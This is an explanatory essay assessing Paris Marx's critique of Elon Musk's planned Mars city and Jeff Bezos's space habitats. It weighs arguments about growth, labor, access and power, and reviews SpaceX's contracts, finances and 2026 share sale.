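# Paris Marx's critique of Elon Musk's and Jeff Bezos's plans to colonize space

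## What do Musk and Bezos want to build in space, and who is Paris Marx?

Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos each own a rocket company and want very large numbers of people to live permanently away from Earth. Musk, who founded SpaceX in 2002, wants a self-sustaining city on Mars as a backup for humanity if Earth becomes uninhabitable. Bezos, the founder of Amazon, started Blue Origin in 2000 and wants people to live in huge rotating habitats in space, like those the physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed in the 1970s. Paris Marx, a Canadian technology critic who hosts the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us*, has argued since 2019 that both plans serve the men promoting them, not humanity. The two plans rest on different arguments, so an objection to one may not apply to the other.

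### Musk's city on Mars

Musk made his case for settling other planets at length in a talk in Guadalajara, Mexico, in September 2016, and published a version of it the next year as *Making Humans a Multi-Planetary Species*. He argues that either people stay on Earth forever and "some eventual extinction event" wipes them out, or they spread to other planets. He disclaims any "immediate doomsday prophecy", and his argument assumes only that some catastrophe will come eventually.

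SpaceX repeated the argument in the prospectus it filed in 2026 before selling shares to the public. "We do not want humans to have the same fate as dinosaurs," the company wrote (Fortune, 2026). It also called this benefit "species-level redundancy", a phrase quoted in Newswav's *Elon Musk's wants to send a million people to Mars*.

A Mars city would have to be "self-sustaining" to serve as a backup, because a settlement that depends on deliveries from Earth would not outlast Earth for long. Musk estimates that such a city would need a million people. NASA's plans for people on Mars envisioned something like an Antarctic research station with a rotating crew, according to The Planetary Society's *A million people in 40 to 100 years* (2016).

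Moving a million settlers to Mars at 100 people per ship would take 10,000 trips. Earth and Mars line up only once every 26 months, so a single ship would need more than 20,000 years. Musk therefore wants a fleet of 1,000 or more ships that leave together, which could carry 100,000 people at each alignment. He estimates that the move would take 20 to 50 alignments, or 40 to 100 years from the first ship's departure, including the time needed to build up the fleet.

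The price has to fall too. Musk estimates that an Apollo-style program would cost $10 billion per passenger, and he wants a ticket to cost about $200,000, roughly the median price of an American house at the time. Most of that 50,000-fold cut would come from reusing rockets many times. He expects to get the rest by refilling ships in orbit, choosing methane as the fuel, and making it on Mars from the planet's carbon dioxide and water ice.

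Musk has kept his goal of a million people on Mars for a decade. In January 2026, SpaceX's board granted him a billion shares, but he receives all of them only if the company reaches a market value of $7.5 trillion and Mars has a permanent colony of at least a million people, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX to Reward Musk for Mars Colony With 1 Million People* (2026).

The dates have moved around much more:

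- **2017:** An illustration in Musk's article showed flights to Mars beginning as soon as 2023, as Fortune (2017) noted.
- **Early 2020s:** Musk was talking about a million people on Mars by 2050, with the first settlers arriving before 2030, according to Scientific American's *Musk and Bezos Offer Humanity a Grim Future in Space Colonies*, an opinion piece hostile to both men's plans.
- **January 2025:** "No, we're going straight to Mars. The Moon is a distraction," he wrote on X, in a post quoted in FOX 13 Seattle's *Musk says SpaceX shifting focus to 'self-growing city' on moon before Mars*. His schedule at around this time had five uncrewed Starships (SpaceX's largest rocket) leaving for Mars in 2026 and crews following in 2028, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Musk Embraces the Moon*.
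- **8 February 2026:** Musk announced that SpaceX had shifted its focus to a "self-growing city" on the Moon. He thought the company could build it in under ten years, "whereas Mars would take 20+ years", a comparison quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk Shifts Focus to Moon as Mars Mission Remains Years Away* (2026).
- **July 2026:** He now expected people on Mars within five years and thousands there within 10 to 12, according to TMTPost's *马斯克绘太空蓝图*. He also hoped to take tens of thousands of people to a lunar base within a decade, a number he himself found outrageous given that only a dozen or so people have ever been to the Moon, as Folk (2026), in *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna*, reported. By the end of the month his estimate for people going to Mars was five to seven years, according to Jin (2026), in *Илон Маск назвал сроки высадки людей на Марсе*.

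In the 2017 article, Musk had argued that the Moon was a poor place for a second civilization because it is small, has no atmosphere, offers fewer resources than Mars and has a day that lasts 28 Earth days. He didn't take any of this back when he announced in February 2026 that he would go to the Moon first. The Independent's *Elon Musk shifts focus to 'self-growing city' on the moon* quotes him as saying that his top priority is "securing the future of civilization" and that going to the Moon would be quicker. He still argued that civilization needed a backup, and he still intended to start on the Mars city within five to seven years.

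### Bezos's million habitats

Bezos gave the fullest public account of his plan in Washington on 9 May 2019, at an event recorded in Blue Origin's *Going to space to benefit Earth (Full event replay)* (2019). He talked about humanity's future for more than twenty minutes before unveiling a full-size mockup of a lunar lander, Blue Moon, according to The Space Review's *Blue Moon and the infrastructure of space settlement* (2019).

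Bezos's argument starts with energy. If energy use keeps growing at current rates, he said, then in a couple of hundred years people would have to cover the entire surface of the Earth with solar cells to meet demand. At 3 percent annual growth, consumption multiplies about 370-fold in two centuries. He told the audience that his projection already assumes people will use energy more efficiently, according to Gizmodo Australia's summary of the talk. Unlimited demand and finite resources would lead to rationing, he argued, and for the first time grandchildren would live worse than their grandparents.

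The solar system, by contrast, offers resources that are unlimited "for all practical purposes". He asked the audience, "do we want stasis and rationing, or do we want dynamism and growth?", and thought the choice was easy.

Bezos had made a more egalitarian version of the point a year earlier, in an onstage interview that Boyle transcribed in *Bezos and Boyle*. A human body runs on about 100 watts, while a person in the developed world uses about 11,000 watts, counting everything from hospitals to air travel. Bezos said that freezing consumption now would shut out the people who don't yet use that much. He also granted that humanity could stay on Earth without going extinct, but he fears it would have to stop growing.

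Bezos's main disagreement with Musk is over the idea of a backup planet. The Economist's *Jeff Bezos's ambition to colonise space is straight from the 1970s* (2019) describes Musk's Mars as an insurance policy, but Bezos has said he dislikes that idea. "There is no Plan B," he told an audience in Washington. "We have to save this planet." Under his plan, heavy industry would move into space, where the sun always shines, and Earth would be "zoned residential and light industry". In 2018 he guessed that much of this work would start to be easier to do in space within "decades, maybe 100 years".

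Bezos expects that, given room to grow, the solar system's population will reach a trillion, more than a hundred times today's, and include "a thousand Mozarts and a thousand Einsteins". These people would live in habitats of a million or more each. That would require roughly a million habitats, which would take about 2,700 years to build at one a day.

That makes it sound more hopeless than it is, because O'Neill expected the residents of each habitat to help build the next ones. If every habitat built one copy of itself in each round, twenty rounds would turn one habitat into just over a million. The total time then depends on how long each round takes and on how anyone builds the first habitat.

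Bezos left both problems to the next generation. "Who is going to do this work? Not me," he said, and pointed to the schoolchildren in the front rows. He said his own generation's job was to build "a road to space", by which he meant making launches much cheaper and using materials found off Earth, beginning with ice on the Moon.

### How an O'Neill cylinder works

An O'Neill cylinder is a very large hollow habitat that spins about its long axis, with people living on the inside of its outer wall. Their bodies tend to travel in a straight line, but the curved wall keeps pushing them inward, and they feel that push under their feet as weight.

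The strength of this artificial gravity is *a* = *ω*²*r*, where *ω* is the rate of spin and *r* the distance from the axis. O'Neill's colonies were to be about a mile wide, according to a May 2019 NBC News article that Axios linked to. A cylinder with a radius of about 800 meters would have to turn about once a minute to give people their normal weight. Weight decreases with *r*, so someone halfway to the axis would weigh half as much, and someone at the axis would weigh nothing. In 99% Invisible's *Home on Lagrange*, O'Neill's widow recalled that he liked to say people walking uphill would start skipping like mountain goats.

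Mirrors would bring in sunlight and solar panels would supply electricity around the clock. Building material was harder to supply, since even weekly space shuttle flights could not have lifted enough of it from Earth. O'Neill wanted to mine the Moon and use a mass driver, an electromagnetic catapult, to launch the material to Lagrange Point 5, a spot equally far from the Earth and the Moon where an object stays put relative to both. He and his colleagues built a working model of the mass driver. He imagined 10,000 people in the first habitat and up to three million in later ones.

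Bezos prefers these structures to planets mainly because he considers planets too small. According to the National Space Society, he argued in 2019 that settling the Moon and Mars would at best double the available surface, which is very little to someone who reasons from compound growth. The doubling holds for dry land, since Mars has 97 percent as much of it as Earth, according to a table in Musk's article.

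Bezos also prefers habitats because Mars is far away, trips there are possible only at long intervals, and its gravity is a bit over a third of Earth's. The builders of a habitat can choose its location and set its gravity by how fast it spins. Bezos expects that most people will want to live near Earth and visit it often, "the same way that you might go to Yellowstone National Park for vacation", as he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in December 2023 (*Transcript for Jeff Bezos*).

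### Von Braun and O'Neill

Neither plan is new. In *Who Inspired Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos' Space Visions?*, an episode of Tech Won't Save Us, Marx and Fred Scharmen discuss what Musk and Bezos take from O'Neill and the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, and what is wrong with basing the future on those ideas. Scharmen teaches architecture and urban design at Morgan State University and wrote *Space Forces*, a critical history of life in outer space.

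Von Braun was among the first to popularize both orbiting habitats and colonies on Mars, and in 1955 he appeared in a Disney program about space flight. He later became chief architect of the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. Before that, he had built V-2 missiles for Nazi Germany, as a party member and a high-ranking SS officer. According to the opinion piece in Scientific American, more people died in the forced-labor camps that produced the missiles than in the missile attacks.

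In 1969, O'Neill asked his first-year physics students at Princeton whether it made more sense to settle another planet's surface or to build free-floating settlements. After months of calculation, they chose to build. The idea gained a following in the years after *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a bestseller by a group called the Club of Rome, whose computer models projected a collapse of global society in the twenty-first century. O'Neill accepted that the planet was limited but argued that the universe was not. Bezos makes the same argument in his 2019 talk, though he worries about energy, while O'Neill worried mostly about overcrowding.

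The evidence for O'Neill's influence on Bezos is stronger than the evidence for von Braun's influence on Musk. Bezos openly acknowledges O'Neill's influence. He read O'Neill's book *The High Frontier* several times in high school and studied at Princeton while O'Neill was there. Farrell's *Jeff Bezos's new plans for space have stirred up old fights* explains that in Washington, Bezos played a clip from a 1975 television discussion between O'Neill and the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, who used the phrase "planetary chauvinism" for his genre's fixation on planets. In the episode's notes, Marx lists Asimov's *Foundation* novels as Musk's inspiration, citing Musk's own word. Von Braun seems more like a shared influence on both men, and Bezos quoted him admiringly in 2023.

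### Paris Marx

Marx grew up in St. John's, Newfoundland, and earned a master's degree in urban geography at McGill University, where he studied Silicon Valley's influence on transportation. He began writing about the technology industry in 2015 and started *Tech Won't Save Us* in 2020. His first book, *Road to Nowhere* (2022), grew out of his master's research and criticizes the industry's plans for cars and cities. His second, *Hyperscale* (2026), is about data centers. He also writes a newsletter, *Disconnect*, and contributes to *The Nation*, where he covered police surveillance cameras, tech layoffs and Brazil's data center boom in the second half of 2026.

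A common target runs through this work, namely techno-utopianism, the belief that technology, more than political change, will bring about an ideal society. Space is one case of it among several for Marx. His main pieces and episodes on the subject include:

- **May 2019:** NBC News' *Jeff Bezos' 'O'Neill colony' dreams ignore the plight of millions*, an opinion piece on the Washington presentation.
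- **August 2022:** *Elon Musk Is Convinced He's the Future. We Need to Look Beyond Him*, an essay in *Time* on Musk's visions more broadly.
- **Undated, 2020 or later:** the podcast episode with Scharmen.

The podcast is an interview show, so many of the arguments on it come from guests, and Marx may not agree with all of them.

Marx also connects the space plans to longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority because most people who could ever live may live then. Longtermists pay particular attention to existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's potential. Plans for a backup city and a trillion future people both fit this view, but that alone doesn't show that either Musk or Bezos started from it.

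## Why does Marx reject Bezos's space habitats?

Marx set out his objections in two essays in 2019. The first was his NBC News opinion piece in May on Bezos's presentation. The second, *Jeff Bezos's Vision of the Future Is Basically Blade Runner*, appeared in November in Jacobin, an American socialist magazine, and the Indian news site The Wire republished it in full.

Marx's four main claims are that Bezos takes endless growth for granted, that workers would build the habitats on terms like those in Amazon's warehouses, that access would depend on wealth, and that billionaires shouldn't decide what happens to the Moon and space. The claim about growth is the strongest. The claims about labor and access rely heavily on two films, and the claim about power is an objection to Bezos more than to habitats.

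### Does humanity have to keep growing?

Marx thinks Bezos's choice between growth in space and rationing on Earth seems unavoidable only if one assumes, as Bezos does, that growth must never end. In the Jacobin essay, Marx traces this assumption to the profit motive and also blames that motive for Amazon's slow action on pollution. On this account, Bezos has mistaken the needs of a company like Amazon for those of humanity.

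The trillion people in Bezos's plan are a goal rather than a forecast. Jacobin's *We Don’t Need Space Colonies, and We Definitely Don’t Need Jeff Bezos* (2019) puts the expected peak of the world's population at 8 to 11 billion, about a hundredth of Bezos's figure.

Bezos's best reply, which he gave in 2018, is that freezing energy use would keep everyone else from living as people in rich countries do. This is a good reason to want growth until everyone has that much energy. If 11 billion people each used his figure of 11,000 watts, the world would need about 120 trillion watts, roughly six times what it uses now. At 3 percent growth a year, it would reach that level in about 60 years. Bezos's Earth covered in solar cells would take another 140 years or so of growth, which fairness to the poor can't justify because everyone would already have as much energy as today's rich. The remaining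 argument for that growth is a preference for a dynamic civilization with a thousand Einsteins, which people can reasonably share or not.

Marx's argument also has a gap, because he shows that Bezos assumed growth but not that Bezos was wrong to want it. His Jacobin essay doesn't explain how an economy without growth would work, or how poorer countries would catch up in one.

Peter Franklin, a former environmental policy adviser who is not on the left, responded to the essay in UnHerd (2019). He agreed that growth can't be infinite on a finite planet and concluded that people will eventually have to end growth or expand beyond the planet, which is close to Bezos's own dilemma. But Franklin thinks Bezos has his priorities in the wrong order, because people will have to prevent catastrophic climate change long before they could move off the planet. He added that there isn't a sensible case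 for moving large numbers of people even to northern Canada, which already has air, water and gravity. He wanted Bezos to use his influence at Amazon to make growth greener, and called anything else a distraction.

It's hard to see how Bezos can get around the problem of timing. He guesses that it will be decades or more before moving heavy industry off Earth starts to get easier. In June 2026, he was still arguing at VivaTech, a technology conference in Paris, that this is the only way to reconcile growth with a livable planet (Euronews, *Jeff Bezos at VivaTech*, 2026). Even if he's right about the long run, moving industry off Earth can't do much about emissions in the next couple of decades.

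### What Bezos and Amazon have done about the climate

In July 2021, the day before he flew to space, Bezos told CNN that critics of billionaires' space trips were "largely right". He said, "We have to do both," meaning work on Earth's problems and look to the future, as quoted in The Hill's *Bezos*.

He can certainly afford both. In 2019 Marx doubted that he was doing both, complaining that Bezos courted the oil and gas industry while talking about saving the Earth. He also thought Amazon's new climate pledge didn't go far enough. The record since then is mixed:

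- **The Climate Pledge:** Amazon promised to reach net-zero carbon emissions by 2040, ten years ahead of the Paris Agreement's goal, in Amazon's *Commits to net zero carbon by 2040* (2019). Signatories have to cut emissions and offset whatever remains. The announcement came a day before some Amazon workers planned to join a climate strike, as Ramey (2019), in *Jeff Bezos Details Amazon’s Net-Zero Carbon Emissions 2040 Goal*, noted.
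- **Electricity and vans:** Amazon had promised 100 percent renewable electricity by 2030 and has bought enough to match its use every year since 2023. It still draws some power from fossil fuels, as GeekWire (2026) explains. It also has 52,700 of the 100,000 electric delivery vans it promised for 2030.
- **Total emissions:** Amazon reports that it emitted 51.2 million metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2019 and 80.9 million in 2025. That is a rise of 58 percent since the pledge, including 16 percent in the last year alone.
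- **The Bezos Earth Fund:** Bezos pledged $10 billion of his own money to climate and nature in 2020, all of it to go out by 2030. The fund had disbursed $1.7 billion by May 2024, according to Si (2024), in *What's inside the $10B Bezos Earth Fund?*, and about $2.3 billion by April 2026, according to Lake (2026), in *Jeff Bezos pledged $10 billion for climate change*.

The climate responds to total emissions, but Amazon defends itself by citing its emissions per dollar of revenue, which fell by 38 percent over the same six years as its revenue grew by 156 percent. It also says it expected emissions to rise before they fell. In 2025, even emissions per dollar rose by 3 percent, the first increase since 2019. Data centers are a large part of the reason. Emissions from capital goods rose by 43 percent that year, and emissions from purchased electricity by 34 percent.

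Bezos stepped down as chief executive in July 2021, so he isn't directly responsible for all of the increase since 2019, but about two-thirds of it had happened by the end of 2021. Marx's verdict on the pledge looks right so far, though the deadline is still 14 years away.

Bezos says that efficiency gains won't keep pace with rising demand, and by Amazon's numbers, they haven't at his own company. Marx could accept that and conclude that growth has to slow down, while Bezos concludes that industry has to leave the planet.

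Bezos does give substantial money to climate work through the Earth Fund, but to meet its deadline the fund would have to spend more than $1.6 billion a year, over four times its average pace so far. Bezos has said he finances Blue Origin by selling $1 billion of Amazon stock each year, according to OPB's *Bezos’s comments on workers after spaceflight draws rebuke* (2021). If he has kept that up, Blue Origin has received more than twice as much from him since 2020 as the fund has paid out.

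### Who would build the habitats?

Marx uses *Blade Runner 2049* to make his argument about labor. In the film, an industrialist named Niander Wallace manufactures replicants, human-like androids who can't disobey orders, to do the work of colonizing space. "Every leap of civilisation was built off the back of a disposable workforce," Wallace says. He can't make replicants fast enough, and he wants millions more so that humanity can number in the trillions.

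Marx thinks Bezos resembles Wallace. Bezos also wants an enormous population and talks about its Mozarts and Einsteins, but he says little about the hundreds of billions of people who won't reach the top of their fields. Marx adds that Bezos wouldn't even need androids, because Amazon already treats its warehouse workers as disposable. Marx says injuries are common and describes handheld scanners that time workers' every movement, including bathroom breaks, and medics on standby in warehouses that Amazon chose not to air-condition.

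Vice published a similar complaint that Bezos doesn't mention the working-class people whose labor his habitats would require. It's fair to ask about them. If residents helped build the next habitats, as O'Neill expected, most residents might work mainly in construction.

But Amazon's warehouses are weak evidence about habitats that other people would build generations from now. By Amazon's own account, the warehouses have also changed since Marx wrote. The company reports that in the six years to 2025, its rate of injuries needing more than basic first aid fell by 43 percent and its rate of injuries causing time off work fell by 70 percent. It says its sites are now climate-controlled. Marx's point about surveillance holds up better. Cameras in Amazon-branded delivery vans now give drivers feedback in real time, and the system notifies the delivery firm if a driver keeps doing something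 unsafe. Amazon presents this as a safety measure.

The comparison with replicants also fails on an important point, because an Amazon worker can quit. Someone living in a habitat might find that much harder if their employer also owned their home, their air supply and the only transport back to Earth. This dependence seems like a better reason to worry than anything in the film, and it applies to any company town in space.

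Bezos expects millions of people to live in space within two decades and robots to take over activities, according to Capital's *Milioane de oameni vor trăi în spațiu în următoarele două decenii*. If robots did most of the construction, it wouldn't require a disposable human workforce, but it would be less clear how the residents were supposed to earn a living.

### Who would get in?

After Bezos's presentation, people most often compared his plan to Neill Blomkamp's film *Elysium*, in which the rich live in an orbiting habitat while everyone else gets by on a ravaged Earth policed by robots. Marx understood the comparison, since the habitats look alike and Bezos is a billionaire, but he thought the reality could be even worse.

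The comparison has a problem, because Bezos's plan reverses the arrangement, with most people in space and Earth as the pleasant place. If Earth kept 10 billion residents out of a trillion, only one person in a hundred could live there, and everyone else would visit. Homes on Earth would then be scarce and expensive, so if access followed wealth, as Marx expects, the poor would be the ones who left.

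*Blade Runner 2049* doesn't quite fit either. Its off-world colonies are supposedly a privilege, and Marx notes that some characters are stuck on Earth because they failed a medical test. But his underlying worry applies whether Earth or space turns out to be the better place to live, because someone has to decide who lives where. Bezos has left that problem, along with building the habitats, to the next generation.

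So far, private space travel has mostly been for the rich and their guests. OPB reported that on the day of Bezos's flight in 2021, Earl Blumenauer, a Democratic congressman, proposed taxing trips that had no research purpose. But we can't infer much about the distant future from who flies now, because air travel also began as a luxury and Bezos wants launches to become much cheaper.

Neither film can prove anything about how real habitats would turn out. Marx seems aware of this, since the notes to *Demystifying the Billionaire Space Race*, a solo podcast episode from 2021, include Ursula K. Le Guin's argument that science fiction isn't predictive. A film can show that a future is imaginable and draw attention to people whom a sales pitch leaves out, and Marx uses *Blade Runner 2049* well for that. But its screenwriters made Wallace a villain, so comparing Bezos to him makes Bezos look villainous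 without providing evidence about what Bezos would do.

Bezos has the same problem. As Farrell points out, Bezos's vision comes out of debates within science fiction, and his pictures of happy people in rotating cylinders are no better evidence than Blomkamp's film.

### Who should decide?

Bezos said in a 2018 interview that space was "the only way" he could see to spend so much money. Marx found this hard to take because Amazon was then working to defeat a small Seattle tax that would have funded help for homeless people. Katie Wilson made the same connection in Crosscut (2020), writing that the interview took place a few days before Amazon's campaign against the tax became aggressive. She observed that Bezos could pay thousands of workers to dig a hole toward China and then fill it in again. Voters have at least some say in how tax money is spent.

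Marx went further in his 2021 episode, arguing that billionaires promote grand futures in space as part of an effort to control the infrastructure there. The description of *Elon Musk Isn't Saving Humanity*, a later Tech Won't Save Us conversation with the writer Manu Saadia, also attributes both men's visions to a need for control.

Jared Isaacman, the head of NASA and a billionaire himself, said in April 2026 that he was grateful to Musk, Bezos and Richard Branson for risking their resources "for the good of all humankind", and called their critics "just outright wrong" (Fortune, 2026). This doesn't answer Marx, because people can benefit from a project without having any say in it, though it may answer critics who think the money is wasted.

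A better reply is that the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires governments to authorize and supervise what their companies do in space, so Bezos can't decide alone what happens to the Moon. How reassuring this is depends on how willing governments are to refuse. NASA may find it awkward to refuse Bezos's company, which it is paying to develop a lander for its Moon program under a multibillion-dollar contract mentioned in The News International's *Jeff Bezos says Moon colonies could save Earth* (2026).

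Marx says he doesn't oppose space research and exploration. Some other writers on the left want to go much further. Jacobin's *We Don’t Need Elon Musk to Explore the Solar System* (2021) endorses Musk's dream of a multiplanetary species, but maintains that only the public sector could carry out a project lasting millennia. Jacobin's *We Can’t Leave Outer Space to the Capitalists* (2023) makes a more practical case for a left-wing space policy, arguing that the left shouldn't ignore the subject because importing minerals from space could disrupt prices and livelihoods for millions or even billions of people.

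These writers distrust billionaires as much as Marx does, but they draw a different conclusion. If the problem is that Bezos is in charge, a democratic government could build the habitats instead. To reject government-built habitats too, Marx would have to rely on his argument about growth, or on the view that people on Earth need the money more.

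## What does Marx think the Mars goal is for?

Marx thinks Musk's city on Mars is mostly marketing. He thinks Musk promotes the city, which nobody can build soon, because the promise helps SpaceX win public contracts, and that those contracts give the company control of space infrastructure. Marx is right that the city isn't coming soon, and SpaceX has gained a great deal of control. But he offers little evidence that talk of Mars won the contracts, and SpaceX now gets far more money from private customers and investors than from the government.

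### The argument of 2021

Marx made his case in *Leave the Billionaires in Space*, which Jacobin published in July 2021, between Richard Branson's flight to the edge of space and Bezos's. The argument has five steps:

1. **Nobody can settle Mars soon.** Life there would be "horrendous for hundreds of years, at least", and the attempt would probably kill many of the people who went.
2. **Promising to settle it wins attention.** Marx calls Musk a marketer rather than an inventor, and thinks he is very good at publicity stunts.
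3. **Attention helps win public contracts.** Marx thinks Bezos flew to space himself because he realized that he had to compete for the notice of the public and of the officials who award contracts.
4. **Contracts bring control.** Money from NASA, the military and telecommunications programs helps SpaceX and Blue Origin control the infrastructure of space.
5. **The spectacle distracts people from climate change.** Shortly before the flights, Lytton in British Columbia had reached 49.6°C and then burned down in a wildfire.

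The description of Marx's solo podcast episode from the same year calls the grand visions of the future "a PR scheme to get huge public contracts".

Marx rejects the suspicion, common among critics of the space race, that billionaires want to escape a ruined Earth. He cites the writer Sim Kern's point that thousands of workers have to support the handful of astronauts on the International Space Station, and that supporting people gets harder with distance. Mars therefore can't be a refuge for anyone. Marx thinks the rich are instead preparing for climate disaster on Earth, with bulletproof vehicles, battery-powered gated communities, several homes each and private jets on standby. His view is more consistent than the escape theory, because a critic can't easily argue both that Mars is uninhabitable and that billionaires are about to move there.

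### Could a million people live on Mars soon?

The 2021 article mostly asserts that settlement is a long way off. Marx got the details in March 2024 from Zach Weinersmith, a cartoonist who wrote the book *A City on Mars* with his wife, the biologist Kelly Weinersmith. Their conversation appeared as The Nation's *What Elon Musk Won't Tell You About Settling Mars* (2024). Weinersmith's main obstacles were these:

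- **Radiation:** Mars is only weakly magnetic, and its atmosphere is about 1 percent as thick as Earth's, as Weinersmith explained in Living on Earth's *A City on Mars and the Perils of Settling Space*. Neither stops much radiation.
- **Soil and sunlight:** The soil contains a lot of perchlorate, a chemical that disrupts hormones. Dust storms can block the sun across the whole planet for weeks, and even on a clear day Mars gets about 40 percent of Earth's sunlight.
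- **Reproduction:** Nobody knows whether people can have healthy children in Martian gravity. Space stations have hosted a scattering of experiments on quail eggs, geckos and rats, with some stillbirths and worrying hormone changes. Weinersmith wants researchers to raise several generations of rodents first, then work up toward primates.
- **Self-sufficiency:** A city would need a sealed ecosystem that recycles its air, water and food. The largest one anyone has tried covered three acres and held eight people. At that ratio, a million people would need a greenhouse twice the size of Singapore.

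Radiation is the easiest problem to quantify. Instruments on NASA's Curiosity mission measured about 1.8 millisieverts a day on the way to Mars and about 0.64 on the surface. A six-month trip would expose an astronaut to more than half of NASA's career limit of 600 millisieverts, and an unshielded settler would reach the limit a little over a year after landing. A dose of 600 millisieverts is serious, but by the usual rule of thumb it adds about three percentage points to a person's lifetime risk of dying from cancer. A link in the notes to Marx's solo episode reads "If we went to Mars, we would get cancer", which is too strong. Settlers could also reduce their exposure by living underground.

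Reproduction and self-sufficiency seem harder, because a settlement must be capable of both. In 2023, Japanese researchers reported that mouse embryos had developed for four days on the space station, which is encouraging but far short of a pregnancy. Biosphere 2, the three-acre experiment in Arizona, needed extra oxygen from outside.

Some engineers told Weinersmith that each of these problems has a solution. He agrees and says settlement isn't impossible, but he objects that the solutions add work until the same few people have to run the farm and the reactor and clean the solar panels. He would fund decades of research on reproduction and ecosystems before sending a lot of people at once. He thinks a million people on Mars in 20 or 30 years is either "bogus" or "an ethical calamity in waiting".

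Marx's first step holds up for the next few decades, though his "hundreds of years" is a guess. But it can't show that Musk is insincere, because people sincerely pursue projects they have badly underestimated, and Musk has underestimated plenty of others.

### Did talk of Mars win the contracts?

The government money Marx lists for SpaceX adds up to about $4.4 billion. He says this shows the company is "heavily reliant" on government, without distinguishing payments for work from subsidies.

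| Award to SpaceX | Amount | Type |
|---|---|---|
| NASA Moon lander | $2.9 billion | Payment for developing and flying a lander |
| Rural broadband | $900 million | Subsidy |
| Space Force launch | $316 million | Payment for a launch |
| Two Falcon 9 contracts | $160 million | Payment for launches |
| Missile-tracking satellites | $149 million | Payment for hardware |

About four-fifths of the total is payment for work. The broadband award was a subsidy, but SpaceX never received it. The Federal Communications Commission rejected the company's application in August 2022 because it doubted that Starlink could deliver the promised service, and confirmed its decision in December 2023.

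Marx also cites an estimate by Space Angels, an investment firm, that the government had given commercial space companies $7.2 billion since 2000. That averages less than $400 million a year for the whole industry, while NASA spends over $20 billion a year. Space Angels also singled out SpaceX as a company whose early success depended on NASA contracts, which supports Marx's argument better than the total does.

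The largest award, for the Moon lander, is also the best test of whether publicity wins contracts. SpaceX won it with a bid of $2.9 billion, while Blue Origin bid about $6 billion. NASA was short of money, so the lower price could easily explain its choice without Musk's fame. Marx doesn't identify a contract that SpaceX won because of its Mars plans. He also observes that Musk keeps quiet about military contracts, which makes it less likely that publicity won those.

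The Mars goal may also have helped SpaceX win the lander contract by shaping what the company built, which is rather different from a PR scheme. The lander is a version of Starship, which SpaceX was already developing to carry people to Mars, so NASA could help fund a rocket that the company wanted to build anyway.

The main defense of the contracts is that SpaceX made spaceflight cheaper. Weinersmith credits the company with cutting launch prices by 75 to 80 percent, after decades in which they hardly fell. An essay at Bunk, a history site, expresses alarm at Musk's power but grants that even SpaceX's harshest critics applaud its lower launch costs, and that the company mostly pays for its own failures. NASA's inspector general estimated in 2019 that a seat on SpaceX's capsule would cost $55 million, compared with $90 million on Boeing's. The total saving to taxpayers is harder to estimate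 because it depends on what NASA would have bought otherwise.

An interviewer at Texas Standard raised this objection with Marx in 2022. He answered that Musk had benefited from a renewed interest in space driven by rivalry between countries, and that money for science might do more good in projects like the James Webb telescope than in sending people to Mars. That's a fair point about priorities, but it doesn't answer the objection, because cheap rockets can also launch telescopes.

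### Who pays SpaceX now?

SpaceX disclosed its finances in May 2026, before selling shares to the public. Its revenue in 2025 was about $18.7 billion, of which a fifth, or roughly $3.7 billion, came from the US government, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). ABI Research reported that Starlink brought in $11.4 billion, including $7.2 billion from consumers. Consumers therefore paid SpaceX nearly twice as much as the government did.

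Starlink is also SpaceX's only profitable business, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX, Ready to Go Public in Massive IPO* reports that the rocket and launch business had an operating loss of $657 million in 2025 despite its government contracts, and that the AI business lost $6.4 billion. Marx's 2021 description of Starlink as "overhyped" now looks wrong as a judgment of the business.

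The government's share may shrink further. Axios reports that the AI company Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power. A full year of those payments would be four times what the government paid SpaceX in 2025.

Marx's claim about control has held up much better. By May 2026, SpaceX had more than 10,400 Starlink satellites in orbit. Ukraine's army came to rely on Starlink in its war with Russia, and in Farrow's *Elon Musk's Shadow Rule* (2023) a Pentagon official complained about having to depend on Musk's "good graces". The essay at Bunk warns that Musk could isolate a nation or hobble an army "with the flick of a switch".

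SpaceX gained this control less directly than Marx described. NASA's early contracts helped it build a cheap rocket, the rocket let it launch thousands of satellites, and customers around the world paid for the satellite service. Musk also controls the company itself. He held 85.1 percent of the votes before the share sale, according to Bloomberg Government, and SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) warned investors that he would still decide the outcome of shareholder votes afterwards.

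### Selling Mars to investors

Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX sold $75 billion of shares in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. Newswav's *Elon Musk says his trillionaire SpaceX IPO is 'inspiring' for humanity* puts the proceeds at over $85 billion, possibly because it includes extra shares that the banks had an option to buy. Even the lower figure equals about twenty years of SpaceX's government revenue at the 2025 rate.

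The valuation was about 95 times the previous year's revenue, so buyers were paying mainly for what SpaceX might become. Morningstar, an investment research firm, thought the shares were worth 53 percent less. Marx discussed the sale that month with Sean O'Kane, a TechCrunch reporter, in an episode from The Nation, *The SpaceX IPO Gives Elon Musk Even More Power* (2026). The episode's description accuses Musk of using "flimsy sci-fi ideas" to justify the price.

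Marx's argument now seems strongest when it is about investors. A government buying a launch can compare bids and pay for results, but an investor buying shares because of plans for the distant future has much less to go on, so an exciting story matters more. Still, nobody can say how much of the share price came from the Mars goal, because SpaceX was also offering investors a more immediate story.

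That story is about orbital data centers, which are solar-powered satellites that do computing work such as running AI. SpaceX merged with xAI, Musk's AI company, in February 2026, and has asked the FCC for permission to launch up to a million of them. According to Scientific American, SpaceX went public partly to pay for these satellites. The company told investors that AI could be a $26.5 trillion market.

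Solar panels in the right orbit get stronger and steadier sunlight than panels on Earth, which is the physical case for putting data centers in space. Whether such data centers would pay off financially depends almost entirely on SpaceX reusing Starship as routinely as its Falcon rockets, according to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*. On a test flight in May 2026, Starship successfully released mock satellites, but SpaceX lost the booster.

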